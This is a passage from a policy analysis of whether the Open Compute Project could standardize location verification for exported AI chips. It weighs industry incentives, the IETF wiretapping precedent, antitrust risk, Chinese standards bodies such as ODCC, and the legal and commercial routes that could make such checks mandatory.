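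Nvidia's own conduct supports Foster's account, which is thin evidence by itself because it is one supporter's memory of private meetings. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story, says the company confirmed that it had built software to estimate which country a chip is in from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that location verification by software is "technically feasible to develop". Eighteen days after MIT Technology Review published Foster's account, Nvidia announced that neocloud customers outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software.

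Neuffer and Foster could both be right, because estimating the country of a new chip whose owner cooperates is much easier than tracking every exported chip, including those their owners are trying to hide. But it is no longer fair to call the basic function "infeasible."

Some of the industry's arguments support using a body like OCP. TechNet, an association of technology companies, wants technical experts to evaluate chip security mechanisms through a collaborative standards process before Congress writes them into law. Taken at face value, that is a reason to start an OCP workstream. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suspects a delaying tactic, complaining of a "Catch-22" in which trade groups want proof that the technology works worldwide but oppose the deployment that would provide it.

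Companies that oppose the mandate have a reason to avoid writing the standard, since a finished specification would remove one of their best objections to the law. That reason disappears once the law passes. Members would then want to influence the technical details, and might write the standard quickly.

### Chip designers

Nvidia objects most strongly to controls that an owner cannot remove. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares building a remote off switch into a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government design that encrypted data but let officials decrypt it. Researchers found fundamental flaws in that design. Nvidia has no such objection to optional software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent.

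NVIDIA presented Fleet Intelligence in those terms. In its December 2025 announcement, it called the service "opt-in" and said the service could not change a GPU's configuration. NVIDIA offers it free and has released the code of the program customers install, so they can check what it collects. In return, the company gets anonymous data on faults across its customers' GPUs, which it plans to use to predict failures.

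The software is no longer opt-in for a neocloud that must run it to buy the chips. Nvidia seems willing to require tracking as a condition of sale when it can choose the customers, the software and the terms. Its objection to a government mandate may therefore be partly about who makes those choices.

An OCP standard would benefit Nvidia less than its rivals. Nvidia has a working service, and a common format would help AMD and smaller designers match it. It would also let customers use verifiers other than Nvidia's. But if Commerce ever required an independent verifier, Nvidia would probably prefer a format that its engineers had helped write.

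A built-in location check could make chips harder to sell in China. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Nvidia's general counsel led an aggressive campaign for permission to sell more chips there. Chip designers also have little direct financial reason to stop smuggling, because they have already been paid for a chip by the time someone diverts it. Their main incentives to stop it are legal risk and political pressure.

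Bot Mutiny reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which an advanced GPU would need a valid license before it could connect. A chip designer could see this as proof that agreeing to location checks leads to licensing, or as a reason to standardize those milder checks while it still can.

### Hyperscalers

Hyperscalers want to know where their own chips are. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters in May 2025 that the company tracks its in-house AI chips, and others in its data centers, for security. Google did not comment. If the account is correct, one of OCP's most powerful members sees value in location tracking but built its system without a shared standard.

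The same companies sell cloud computing abroad, where monitoring is bad for business. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include cloud and hardware companies, made this argument in March 2026 in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. ITI's Mike Flynn concedes that there are "valid commercial reasons for companies to pursue location verification". He is more worried by the Act's mention of "workload verification methods", since a cloud company could lose customers if it had to tell the US government what they were computing. A hyperscaler might therefore vote for a location check but against anything resembling compute metering.

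Hyperscalers don't oppose export restrictions on principle. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* reports that Amazon and Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip exporters certify that they had met US demand before shipping to countries such as China. Meta and Google took no public position. The bill would have left more accelerators for American cloud companies, at Nvidia's expense. Stopping smuggling has a little of the same appeal, because legitimate buyers could have had the smuggled accelerators. But a location check would also apply to the hyperscalers' own data centers in places like Dublin.

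### Server makers and foreign customers

Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the Chip Security Act by voice vote a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in a diversion case. An honest server maker would benefit from a cheap way to show that its products had reached the right buyer.

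Server makers might not want to see chips' location reports, because their protection from liability for what resellers do depends on not knowing about a planned diversion, and the reports could reveal one. They might therefore prefer that chips report to a third party. They would have trouble insisting on this at OCP, where no company that mainly makes servers had a Steering Committee seat in September 2025.

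Customers outside the United States could lose the most from a badly designed check. TechNet argues that their governments could see it as giving the US permanent visibility into systems inside their borders, even if nobody accessed user data. They might then require local alternatives to American hardware. In a letter on behalf of 80 member companies, ITI (2025) predicts that Chinese chipmakers would advertise their products as "tracking-free". *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a more conditional warning that such policies could erode trust "if not carefully calibrated".

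These predictions are plausible, but TechNet and ITI are lobbying against the bill, and neither identifies a customer that has turned down an American chip for this reason. Some buyers might welcome a check. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Cotton's office (2025) writes that Malaysian officials have begun cracking down on diversion to protect their country's access to advanced US chips. A Malaysian data center that fears losing its supply has more reason to agree than one in a country where Washington has few concerns about smuggling.

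### Why Caliptra and S.A.F.E. were easier

Although OCP's members compete with each other, they agreed on Caliptra and S.A.F.E. because each could save money and none wanted attackers to succeed. S.A.F.E. spared them duplicate audits of the same firmware. Microsoft gave a similar reason in 2023 for joining AMD, Google, Meta and Nvidia in writing common management requirements for accelerators.

The savings from a shared design apply to a governance feature only if members expect to build one anyway. If five companies must each develop a location check, a shared design saves four rounds of work, but if none of them has to, doing nothing is cheapest. This is the main reason a credible threat of legislation could change votes at OCP even before any rule took effect.

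OCP's members would have less of a common adversary in chip governance than they had with Caliptra. They would all want to stop a thief who steals accelerators from a data hall, much as they all want to stop a contractor who loads altered firmware. But a smuggler may be a paying customer, and the check would have to treat every member that owns chips as a possible smuggler, whereas Caliptra didn't require any member to accept being treated as a suspect.

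### The best case for agreement

Faster export approval is the strongest incentive. Suppose a cloud company waits an extra month for permission to ship $400 million of accelerators. At a 10 percent annual cost of capital, that month costs it about $3.3 million, before counting any lost sales. Avoiding that one delay could pay for the location firmware, which Avellar and Grunewald expect to cost less than a third as much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues more broadly that confidence about where chips end up would let the United States export more of them.

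However, members can't count on the reward yet. Senator Cotton suggested in a letter that US and Malaysian officials develop priority customs clearance for chips with anti-diversion mechanisms, but the letter isn't binding. Companies would be committing to a feature now for a benefit that a later administration could withdraw. OCP's sponsors would have a much easier job if Commerce first committed in writing to specific benefits for compliant chips.

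Theft detection could appeal to members without any promise from the government. An owner of thousands of accelerators would like to know if some of them started responding from another country, and an insurer or lender might too. But the owner can run the location checks itself without letting Commerce query the chips, and it can turn the system off before selling them. Members could agree to owner-run checks and leave the governance part unresolved.

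A single standard would help most if several governments imposed different rules. Manufacturers could build one mechanism, and a cloud company could manage its Nvidia and AMD chips with the same tools. But a well-designed common interface might also encourage more governments to demand access, since manufacturers would already have paid to develop it. Members would have to decide whether a standard was more likely to prevent a patchwork of rules or encourage one.

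These incentives could plausibly lead OCP's members to agree to an optional specification. They are too weak to make members volunteer for compute metering, which would expose customers' work, or licensing, which would let an outsider disable a chip.

### The internet engineers who refused

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, faced a similar request in 1999, when it had to decide whether to build wiretapping functions into its standards. Engineers working on internet telephony had raised the question because many countries required telephone equipment to support interception.

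In *The IETF's position on technology to support legal intercept* (1999), the IETF's steering group (IESG) asked all participants whether it would matter if their employers considered wiretapping a business necessity. It also asked whether engineers could sensibly standardize legal requirements that might change several times during a product's life. The second question applies well to AI chips, because US export rules have changed repeatedly since 2022.

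Nearly 500 people joined the mailing list for the debate, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. In a show of hands, few strongly supported adding the functions and many opposed them, while a sizable group abstained. The policy that followed, known as RFC 2804, took no position on whether wiretapping was right. IETF (2000) announced only that the organization would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing its standards. Its reasons apply to OCP unevenly:

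| The IETF's reason | How well it applies to a location check at OCP |
|---|---|
| National laws differ, so an international body is the wrong forum | Well: OCP's members sell worldwide, and other governments could ask for their own checks |
| Extra functions add complexity, which weakens security | Partly: the check adds code that attackers can reach, but it can reuse existing keys and signatures |
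| Someone must protect access to the wiretap | Partly: a stolen verifier key could reveal where chips are; under licensing, a stolen key could be far more damaging |
| Existing network features already allow much wiretapping | Partly: attestation already identifies chips, but it doesn't locate them |
| Users need strong encryption | Hardly: a location check need not weaken encryption |

The biggest difference between wiretapping and a location check is secrecy. The IETF defined wiretapping as happening without the knowledge of the people communicating, and much of its security argument follows from that, because no one can promise users privacy on a system with a hidden listener. A location check can be entirely visible to the chip's owner, who could read the specification, see each challenge arrive and log the replies.

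Two of the IETF's other observations are harder to answer. It warned that tools designed for one purpose tend to be used for others, and Foster's plan to move from location checks to operating licenses is a good example. It also doubted that internet wiretapping would work well against an alert and technically competent target. Many smugglers fit that description, although they can't beat a location check by making a signal travel faster than light.

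Work on interception continued despite the IETF's refusal. Telephone standards bodies wrote interception standards, and Cisco published its own architecture in the IETF's document series. A note from the steering group referred readers to RFC 2804 for an explanation of why such designs came from individual vendors and were not IETF standards. Publishing the architecture fitted the IETF's view that engineers should describe interception mechanisms openly so that others can find the weaknesses. OCP could likewise publish one chipmaker's message format without requiring it in any product.

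OCP would probably find it harder than the IETF to refuse on principle. People take part in the IETF as individuals, whereas OCP is a trade association whose votes belong to companies, some of which need export licenses. In its 1999 message, the IETF's steering group asked whether "some industry consortium" might do the work if the IETF would not.

### When competitors agree on a restriction

A joint agreement is attractive because if every chip designer adds the location check, none of them can win customers by leaving it out. No company can get that protection alone. But antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from making that kind of agreement.

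Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on the subject, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, automatically, but they usually judge technical standards under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its losses, so even a weak case can worry a company's lawyers.

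A specification that only defines how a chip answers a location challenge would carry little antitrust risk. The risk would grow if Google, Meta and Microsoft agreed to stop buying accelerators without the feature, or if chip designers jointly refused to supply customers who wouldn't switch it on. A startup whose accelerator lacked a suitable root of trust could then claim that its largest potential buyers had organized a boycott. The hyperscalers can write a specification together, but each should decide separately whether to require it in its purchase contracts.

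OCP's members could defend a location standard against an antitrust claim by showing that it made products work together or lowered costs. Their defense would be weaker if they argued only that the standard helped national security. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason concerns effects on competition, not whether competition is good for society.

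The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying organization's standards work. If the organization notifies the antitrust agencies in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses for the activities covered by the notice. But the act doesn't protect the companies taking part, so Nvidia or Google could still face triple damages.

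OCP might not qualify either. The act covers bodies whose procedures provide for openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus. OCP's operating policy does not define consensus or include an appeals process. Unless its bylaws do both, OCP would have to change its procedures before relying on the act.

Members would have more legal protection if they lobbied for a government mandate than if they agreed on the requirement through OCP. US antitrust law generally gives competitors immunity when they petition the government together, even for a rule that would hurt their rivals. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court declined to extend that immunity to a steel company that had helped pack a private association's meeting with 230 new members to vote down plastic tubing for electrical wires. The Court did not treat the association as a legislature, even though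 state and local governments routinely adopted its electrical code.

Members could reduce the antitrust risk by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter would not stop a private lawsuit, so cautious lawyers would probably also advise OCP to make the location check optional, keep purchasing plans out of meetings and let any supplier use the specification. Following that advice would protect the members, but each company would then decide for itself whether to use the check.

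## What would Chinese companies and standards bodies do?

If OCP approved a location check, Chinese companies would probably leave it out of the servers they build and keep using the rest of OCP's designs. They would have trouble blocking the approval, since no Chinese company had a seat on OCP's board or Steering Committee in late 2025. They also depend less on OCP than they once did, because two Chinese bodies with much closer ties to their government now write open server specifications. A clause that gave the US Commerce Department a role in every accelerator could provoke a harsher response. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia and cited a US chip-tracking proposal that had not yet reached a vote.

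### From Scorpio to ODCC

Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, then China's three largest internet companies, started their own rack project, Scorpio, in October 2011, six months after Facebook launched OCP. DatacenterDynamics reports that Intel supported the project and that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, joined in 2012. The Open Data Center Committee (ODCC) followed in 2014 and extended the work from racks to modular data centers.

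Like OCP, Scorpio arose because large buyers wanted cheaper servers and the established manufacturers were not redesigning them. Its first standard came out in 2012. The second, in 2014, changed the rack's dimensions and set common power supplies and hardware interfaces. Baohong He, ODCC's vice chairman, told DatacenterDynamics that users drove Scorpio, whereas government bodies, research institutes and manufacturers had driven most earlier Chinese innovation in computing. The research firm Gartner expected racks built to the second standard to make up at least half of Alibaba's and Baidu's server purchases in 2015.

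Scorpio was never purely Chinese. Dell and Nvidia took part in the first two versions, with Intel as technical consultant.

The UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre describes ODCC as a nonprofit that companies and institutions formed voluntarily, and lists its sponsors as Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, China Telecom, China Mobile and CAICT. By 2017 ODCC had working groups on servers, data centers, networks, and testing and certification. DMTF (2017), the body behind the SPDM attestation protocol, calls it a "national industry standards organization". Both descriptions are reasonable, because companies set much of the agenda, but the state owns China Telecom and China Mobile, and He was also deputy director of CAICT's communication standards institute.

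ODCC has since moved into AI hardware. Its ETH-X project, which Tencent and CAICT have led since 2024, aims to connect many accelerators over Ethernet so that they work like one large machine, which the Chinese industry calls a "supernode". China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major computing vendor, including Huawei, Lenovo and Sugon, showed one at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. ODCC has no known project on location checks or any other governance feature.

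### The Open Compute Technology Committee

A second Chinese body, the Open Compute Technology Committee (OCTC), held its first summit in Beijing in April 2023. China Standardization (2023) reports that the committee had more than 40 members and had begun work on standards for liquid cooling, rack-scale servers and AI computing. Its name and aims resemble OCP's, but its founders include a bank and an electricity grid operator as well as technology companies.

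| | OCP | ODCC | OCTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 2011 | 2014, from a 2011 project | 2023 |
| Leading companies | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Intel, AMD, Arm, Nvidia | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, China Mobile, China Telecom | Baidu, Inspur, China Mobile, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, State Grid |
| Link to government | No government seat on the board or Steering Committee in late 2025 | A ministry's research academy is a sponsor | Several founders are state-owned |

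How the two Chinese bodies vote is less clear than how OCP does. But China's industry ministry has its own researchers inside ODCC, so ODCC could probably adopt a governance feature quickly if Beijing wanted one, and would be very unlikely to adopt one that Beijing opposed.

OCP may also seem less independent of the US government to Chinese observers than to American ones. In October 2025, Open Compute Project's *OCP Alliance Partners* listed formal agreements with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, and with the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does national security research for the US government. Neither agreement has any known connection to chip governance, but a Chinese critic of a location clause could easily cite them.

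### Chinese companies inside OCP

Several of the companies behind ODCC and OCTC also joined OCP. Inspur, China's largest server maker, became a Platinum member in January 2017, according to Inspur (2017). Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei joined at the same level. DatacenterDynamics' *Alibaba jumps on the Open Compute bandwagon* reports that Alibaba had to pay $40,000 a year, contribute at least one piece of intellectual property and donate 3,120 hours of engineers' time, or about one and a half full-time jobs.

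Inspur did the most to build OCP's following in China. It organized OCP China Day, which drew more than 1,100 people to Beijing in August 2022. *OCP China Day 2022 Discuss Sustainable Data Center Development with Open Compute* (Helvie and Ye, 2022) lists participants from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Ye was OCP's community lead for China and Inspur's chief architect at the same time.

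Chinese engineers also worked on OCP's common design for accelerator modules, the part of its hardware where a location check would matter most. At an OCP event in China, engineers from Facebook and Baidu presented the design together. Inspur presented a reference system it had developed with Baidu and Enflame, a Chinese AI chip designer.

Of these companies, Alibaba and Lenovo are probably still members in 2026. Wikipedia's article on OCP lists both as members as of February 2025. OCP's home page still carried an Alibaba endorsement in October 2025, but this is weak evidence because the quotation came from the announcement that Alibaba was joining. Alibaba Cloud's *Highlights of Chinese Enterprises at the 2024 OCP Global Summit* describes talks by Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, at that year's summit in California. It is uncertain whether Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Inspur are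 still members, as there is no similarly recent public sign of their membership.

Chinese companies have little formal power at OCP. OCP picks new directors from its advisory board, and none of the board's members as of December 2025 (Ampere, Samsung, Seagate and Supermicro) is Chinese (Open Compute Project, *Advisory Board*).

### What the Entity List restricts

Companies need a license to supply the foreign organizations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Commerce added Inspur, then an active OCP member, in March 2023, as DatacenterDynamics' *US government blacklists China's largest server maker Inspur* noted. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Govt Blacklists Chinese Tech Firms Loongson and Inspur* reports that Commerce denies such licenses by default and that the restriction also covers some products made outside the United States. Commerce added six Inspur subsidiaries in March 2025, according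 to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*.

The US Entity List restricts what others may send to Inspur, but it does not bar Inspur from joining an association or paying dues. However, telling a foreign company about controlled technology can count as an export, so an engineer who explains a chip design at a meeting could break the law.

American industry groups handled this risk differently after the Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019. The OpenFabrics Alliance, which promotes software for fast networks, suspended Huawei from its private meetings and files, as it explained in *Recent OFA action concerning Huawei*. The Linux Foundation (2019) said that export rules do not cover software that its projects publish openly.

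Many companies chose to say nothing in meetings that listed companies attended. Commerce concluded that this was hurting the United States, and it loosened the rules in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Under the latest version, which the Federal Register (2024) published in July of that year, technology or software that someone shares for standards work falls outside the export rules if it meets two conditions:

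1. It is low-level technology that Commerce controls lightly or not at all, or it belongs to certain categories of cryptography.
2. The standard is already public, or the participants intend to publish it.

The rule is about the activity, so it applies whether or not OCP is formally a standards body. The rule also covers testing products against a published standard. Commerce removed a requirement that compliance with the standard be voluntary, so a location specification could keep the exemption even if Congress later made compliance mandatory.

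Suppose an Nvidia engineer and an Inspur engineer join the same OCP call about location checks. The Nvidia engineer could probably explain how an accelerator should sign its reply, because this is cryptography for a specification that OCP will publish. Explaining how the accelerator's circuits resist tampering would be riskier, since Commerce controls the technology behind Nvidia's most advanced chips much more strictly. If OCP kept part of the specification secret so that smugglers couldn't study it, that part would lose the exemption as well.

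An Inspur engineer could join OCP's project calls and mailing lists even if Inspur were not a member, because Open Compute Project's *OCP Governance* (2023) opens them to everyone. OCP does not appear to have announced any limits on companies on the Entity List. The OIF, an industry group for optical networking, warns that it may exclude these companies from some confidential product tests, and it makes each participant responsible for its own disclosures.

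The closest precedent for Inspur's return to full participation comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an American group that writes computer benchmarks and had 12 Chinese members. The export rules had forced it to stop developing its server efficiency test with members on the Entity List. It lobbied for changes and set up a separate group for international standards, and in June 2025 it invited the excluded companies back (SPEC, 2025). The committee working on the next version of the test includes AMD, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and IEIT, the new name of Inspur's server company, so several of OCP's most powerful members already write a standard with Inspur.

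Commerce loosened the rules because it decided that the danger of American companies withdrawing from standards work "far outweighs" the risk of sharing low-level technology. If they withdrew, other countries would write competing standards without them. Commerce would also be the main user of a location check, and if the check drove Chinese companies out of OCP, it would encourage the kind of split that Commerce changed its rules to prevent.

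### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, reducing its performance to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. About two weeks later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the chip.

The regulator relied on claims by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia had mature technology to locate its chips and shut them down remotely. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator also cited US lawmakers' call for tracking functions in exported chips. The Chip Security Act had then been before Congress for only about two months and had not advanced. TRT World (2025) quotes the regulator as acting under China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws, so it already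 had laws it could use against a chip with a location check.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. It then published the post on backdoors and kill switches to reassure Chinese customers that no such functions existed and to tell American politicians not to require them. Nvidia rejected the comparison with features for finding a lost phone, arguing that those are optional and under the user's control.

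Despite the denial, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies by August 12 discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Beijing may have wanted to steer sales to Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, but the notices' emphasis on government work suggests that the security concern was at least partly sincere.

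Nvidia's later software for estimating a chip's country showed that the location tracking alleged by the regulator was feasible, but no public evidence has emerged to support its other accusation, that the H20 can be shut down remotely. An OCP specification could make it easy to distinguish location tracking from remote shutdown, because anyone could read what the location check does and test whether it does anything else. But the specification could not prove that the chip has no hidden functions, and Chinese regulators have little reason to trust an American chipmaker's assurance that it has none.

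### China's own trusted-computing standards

China had already declined to rely on a foreign root of trust in the 2000s. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip in many servers and PCs, came from an industry group led by American companies and used foreign cryptography. China had restricted foreign encryption products since 1999. In 2007 its cryptography authority published a specification for a domestic equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module. Like the TPM, it stores measurements of the software that ran, protects keys and signs attestations, but it uses Chinese algorithms. Some foreign manufacturers sold PCs in China without a working TPM.

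The two designs later moved closer together. Version 2.0 of the TPM specification, from 2014, lets manufacturers choose among cryptographic algorithms, including Chinese ones. A Chinese company can therefore make a chip that accepts the same commands as an American TPM but uses Chinese algorithms.

China objected to depending on foreign cryptography and chips, but evidently not to attestation itself. Caliptra would face the same objection because its signatures follow US government standards, although its open-source license would let a Chinese designer replace those signatures.

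Resistance to a location check would probably be stronger than the TPM precedent suggests, because a TPM reports to the computer's owner, while the check would report to a foreign government trying to keep advanced chips out of China.

### Would Chinese members block the clause or leave?

Chinese members have few ways to block a specification. A Platinum member gets three votes in Steering Committee elections, far too few to change the result alone, and no vote on the specification itself. Its engineers could object on open calls. Its strongest option would be to refuse to license a patent that the design needs, but the other companies could probably design around the patent.

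Leaving OCP would be easy for a Chinese company, because it would lose its votes and logo but not its right to use the designs. It could take its new ideas to ODCC or OCTC. The H20 dispute is the best evidence that Beijing might encourage companies to leave, and state-owned companies would find that hard to ignore.

There is also good evidence against a general exit by Chinese companies. In September 2026, Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon became Platinum members of the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used AI software (Linux Foundation, *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai*, 2026). Cambricon has been on the Entity List since 2022. As of October 2025, Alibaba also sat on the board of UALink, a consortium for linking accelerators, alongside AMD, Google, Intel, Meta and Microsoft. Chinese companies still see value in these groups after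 years of export controls, but neither group has asked its members to help enforce those controls.

Members could instead press OCP to register outside the United States. The foundation behind RISC-V, an open design for processors, moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 after some members worried about American trade restrictions. OCP would find a move harder to justify, because the companies that run it are mostly American and would remain subject to US law wherever OCP was registered.

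Alibaba's ability to justify its membership would depend heavily on the wording of the clause. If every accelerator had to list the US Commerce Department as a verifier, Alibaba would have trouble explaining to Chinese regulators why it belonged to the organization that wrote the rule. It could defend staying much more easily if the specification only defined an optional reply to challenges that the accelerator's owner chose to let through.

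### Would they ignore an optional clause?

Chinese companies would most likely use OCP specifications without the location check, because this requires nothing of anyone. A Chinese server maker could copy a specification, delete the check and sell the result to Chinese customers, who would probably prefer a server without it. OCP's rules for its China community give the community "a lot of flexibility" to adapt requirements and offer "unique solutions to local adopters", as long as it respects the tenets and project charters. Chinese companies have also shown with Scorpio that they are willing to take OCP's general approach and write a different standard for their own market.

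The check would still largely serve its main purpose if Chinese companies and standards bodies ignored OCP. An accelerator smuggled from Dublin to Shenzhen would fail the timing test, and the Commerce Department could detect the failure without landmarks in China or help from Chinese companies.

Chinese-owned server makers that operate abroad are a bigger problem. The OECD's *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident database, reports that Inspur's American subsidiary renamed itself Aivres and continued to buy advanced Nvidia hardware and export it through Southeast Asia, and that federal authorities are investigating. Such a company could build servers to a specification that omits the location check and sell them in Malaysia as easily as in China.

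This is another reason to require the accelerator itself to answer location challenges. A server maker could fit a security card that never answers them, but it would have much more trouble removing a function from an Nvidia chip whose firmware only Nvidia can sign. If the accelerator had to answer, the location check would depend on a handful of chip designers, and Chinese server makers' opinion of the specification would matter much less.

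Chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers would remain outside the system. This hardly matters for export enforcement, because the United States is not trying to stop Huawei's chips from reaching China, but it would matter a great deal for an agreement that limited AI development in both countries.

### Could ODCC adopt a matching clause?

ODCC would have a reason to adopt a location check if China and the United States agreed to declare where their largest AI clusters were and let each other verify the declarations. American officials would then want signed replies from Huawei accelerators in Shanghai, and Chinese officials would want them from Nvidia accelerators in Virginia. OCP and ODCC could publish the same message format, while each country's chipmakers kept their own keys and algorithms. The TPM shows that this is technically possible.

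The cooperation also has a precedent. In July 2017, DMTF announced an alliance with ODCC to align their server and network standards. ODCC could join DMTF's working groups as a non-voting participant, comment on drafts and use DMTF's material in its own specifications, and DMTF could review ODCC's plans in return. The work centered on Redfish, a standard for managing servers remotely, and its success did not depend on anyone trusting a foreign government.

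A location agreement would need more trust, particularly about the landmarks. Tokyo is about 1,760 km from Shanghai, so a signal in straight fiber would take at least 17.6 milliseconds to go there and back. A verifier in Tokyo that allowed for a faster radio link could conclude only that the chip was within 2,640 km, a radius that also includes Beijing. American officials would need a landmark much closer to the data center, and the Chinese government would have to allow it. They would also need to make sure nobody had moved the landmark or altered its clock. China would want the same rights in Virginia, and the hyperscalers there might object more strongly than they would to checks by the Commerce Department.

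No such agreement exists, and there is no public sign that OCP and ODCC have discussed one. In October 2025, OCP's formal alliance partners included DMTF but not ODCC, which offers an indirect route. If DMTF added a location challenge to SPDM, OCP and ODCC could each refer to it in their own specifications without negotiating with each other. ODCC's engineers could also comment on the draft if ODCC's 2017 alliance with DMTF is still active.

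## What would make the features mandatory?

A governance feature becomes mandatory when someone makes it a condition of something others need, such as an order, a signature, a license or the right to export. The Chip Security Act would be the strongest such condition, and Congress may pass it within weeks. But the June 2026 text would let the Commerce Department accept audits or a company's own certification in place of a technical check. It also does not refer to any industry standard, so an OCP specification would become binding under the act only if Commerce chose to use it.

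| Route | Who must comply | Who escapes | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's purchase condition | Suppliers that want the order | The buyer itself; other buyers' data centers | The buyer |
| Seller's condition of sale | Customers that want more chips | Second-hand buyers; customers of other chipmakers | The seller |
| Microsoft's signing rule | Makers of some start-up firmware | Makers of firmware that Microsoft doesn't sign | Microsoft |
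| Federal procurement | Government contractors | Companies with no federal business | Federal agencies and courts |
| Export license conditions | License holders | Exporters that need no license | Commerce |
| Statute | Everyone the act covers | Companies and chips it exempts | Commerce and federal prosecutors |

### Conditions of purchase and sale

Based on conversations with a few engineers at OCP's summit, SemiAnalysis predicted in 2022 that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in every processor, networking chip, and memory or storage controller that suppliers sold for their data centers. Neither company appears to have announced such a requirement, although both aimed to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024.

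A buyer that requires Caliptra would still have to ask for a location check separately. SemiAnalysis quotes Microsoft's Bryan Kelly as wanting to keep the design "very clean and lean", without the extra functions that managers like to add to security hardware.

Hyperscalers buy enough chips for such a request to matter. For the quarter that ended in January 2025, Nvidia told investors that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data center revenue. Nvidia discusses consumer internet companies such as Meta separately, so the hyperscalers' full share may have been nearer 60 percent. They also use most of the chips they design themselves. If those in-house chips supply a fifth of new AI computing capacity, and hyperscalers buy 60 percent of the rest, their total share is

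0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

or about two-thirds. The inputs are rough, and anything from half to three-quarters is plausible.

A chipmaker would find it hard to refuse if customers as large as the hyperscalers required a governance feature. It would probably also build the feature into the chips it sells to everyone else, since a separate design would cost more. But a hyperscaler can only make its supplier build the feature. It cannot make a data center in Malaysia connect its chips to a landmark server, and it has little reason to require its own data centers to report to the Commerce Department.

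A seller's condition, such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement, can apply to the data center in Malaysia, though Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. According to Martin, Nvidia will also keep checking in person that products are still at customers' sites. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that neoclouds must disclose their customers and each customer's needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia can reportedly take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a claim that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

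Nvidia can enforce these terms by refusing future sales, which is a severe penalty while demand exceeds supply. That penalty would matter much less to a front company that planned to buy one large shipment and disappear.

### Microsoft's signature

Microsoft has required other companies to get outside security reviews without relying on a law or a purchase contract. Most PCs and many servers have UEFI firmware, the software that starts a machine before the operating system, that trusts Microsoft's certificates. With secure boot on, these machines will run start-up code that Microsoft has signed. A company that sells a network card with its own start-up code therefore needs Microsoft's signature for the card to work on most machines without special setup.

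*Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* (Pratishtha, 2025) announced that companies submitting this code would need an annual security audit from October 2025. The auditor must be independent, specialize in reviewing code for security, and be approved by Microsoft. *Microsoft UEFI Signing Requirements* (kevintremblay, 2021) gives October 20, 2025, as the effective date of the current signing rules.

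Microsoft's announcement requires an outside audit but does not specify a S.A.F.E. review. Microsoft promises later guidance on how to find a qualifying auditor, and it could well accept S.A.F.E.'s laboratories, since they do this kind of review.

The rule has an exception for shim, a small program that lets Linux start under secure boot. Microsoft accepts the process of shim's own review board unless the submission includes other code that the board can't cover. Code that Microsoft has already signed keeps working on machines that trust the older certificate, so the audits affect only new submissions.

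The rule largely does not apply to AI accelerators, because the chipmaker signs their main firmware. It also covers only the quality of code and does not require any particular function. Still, it shows that a company whose signing key everyone needs can set conditions for a whole industry. Nvidia holds that key for its own accelerators, so it would be setting the condition for itself.

### Federal contracts

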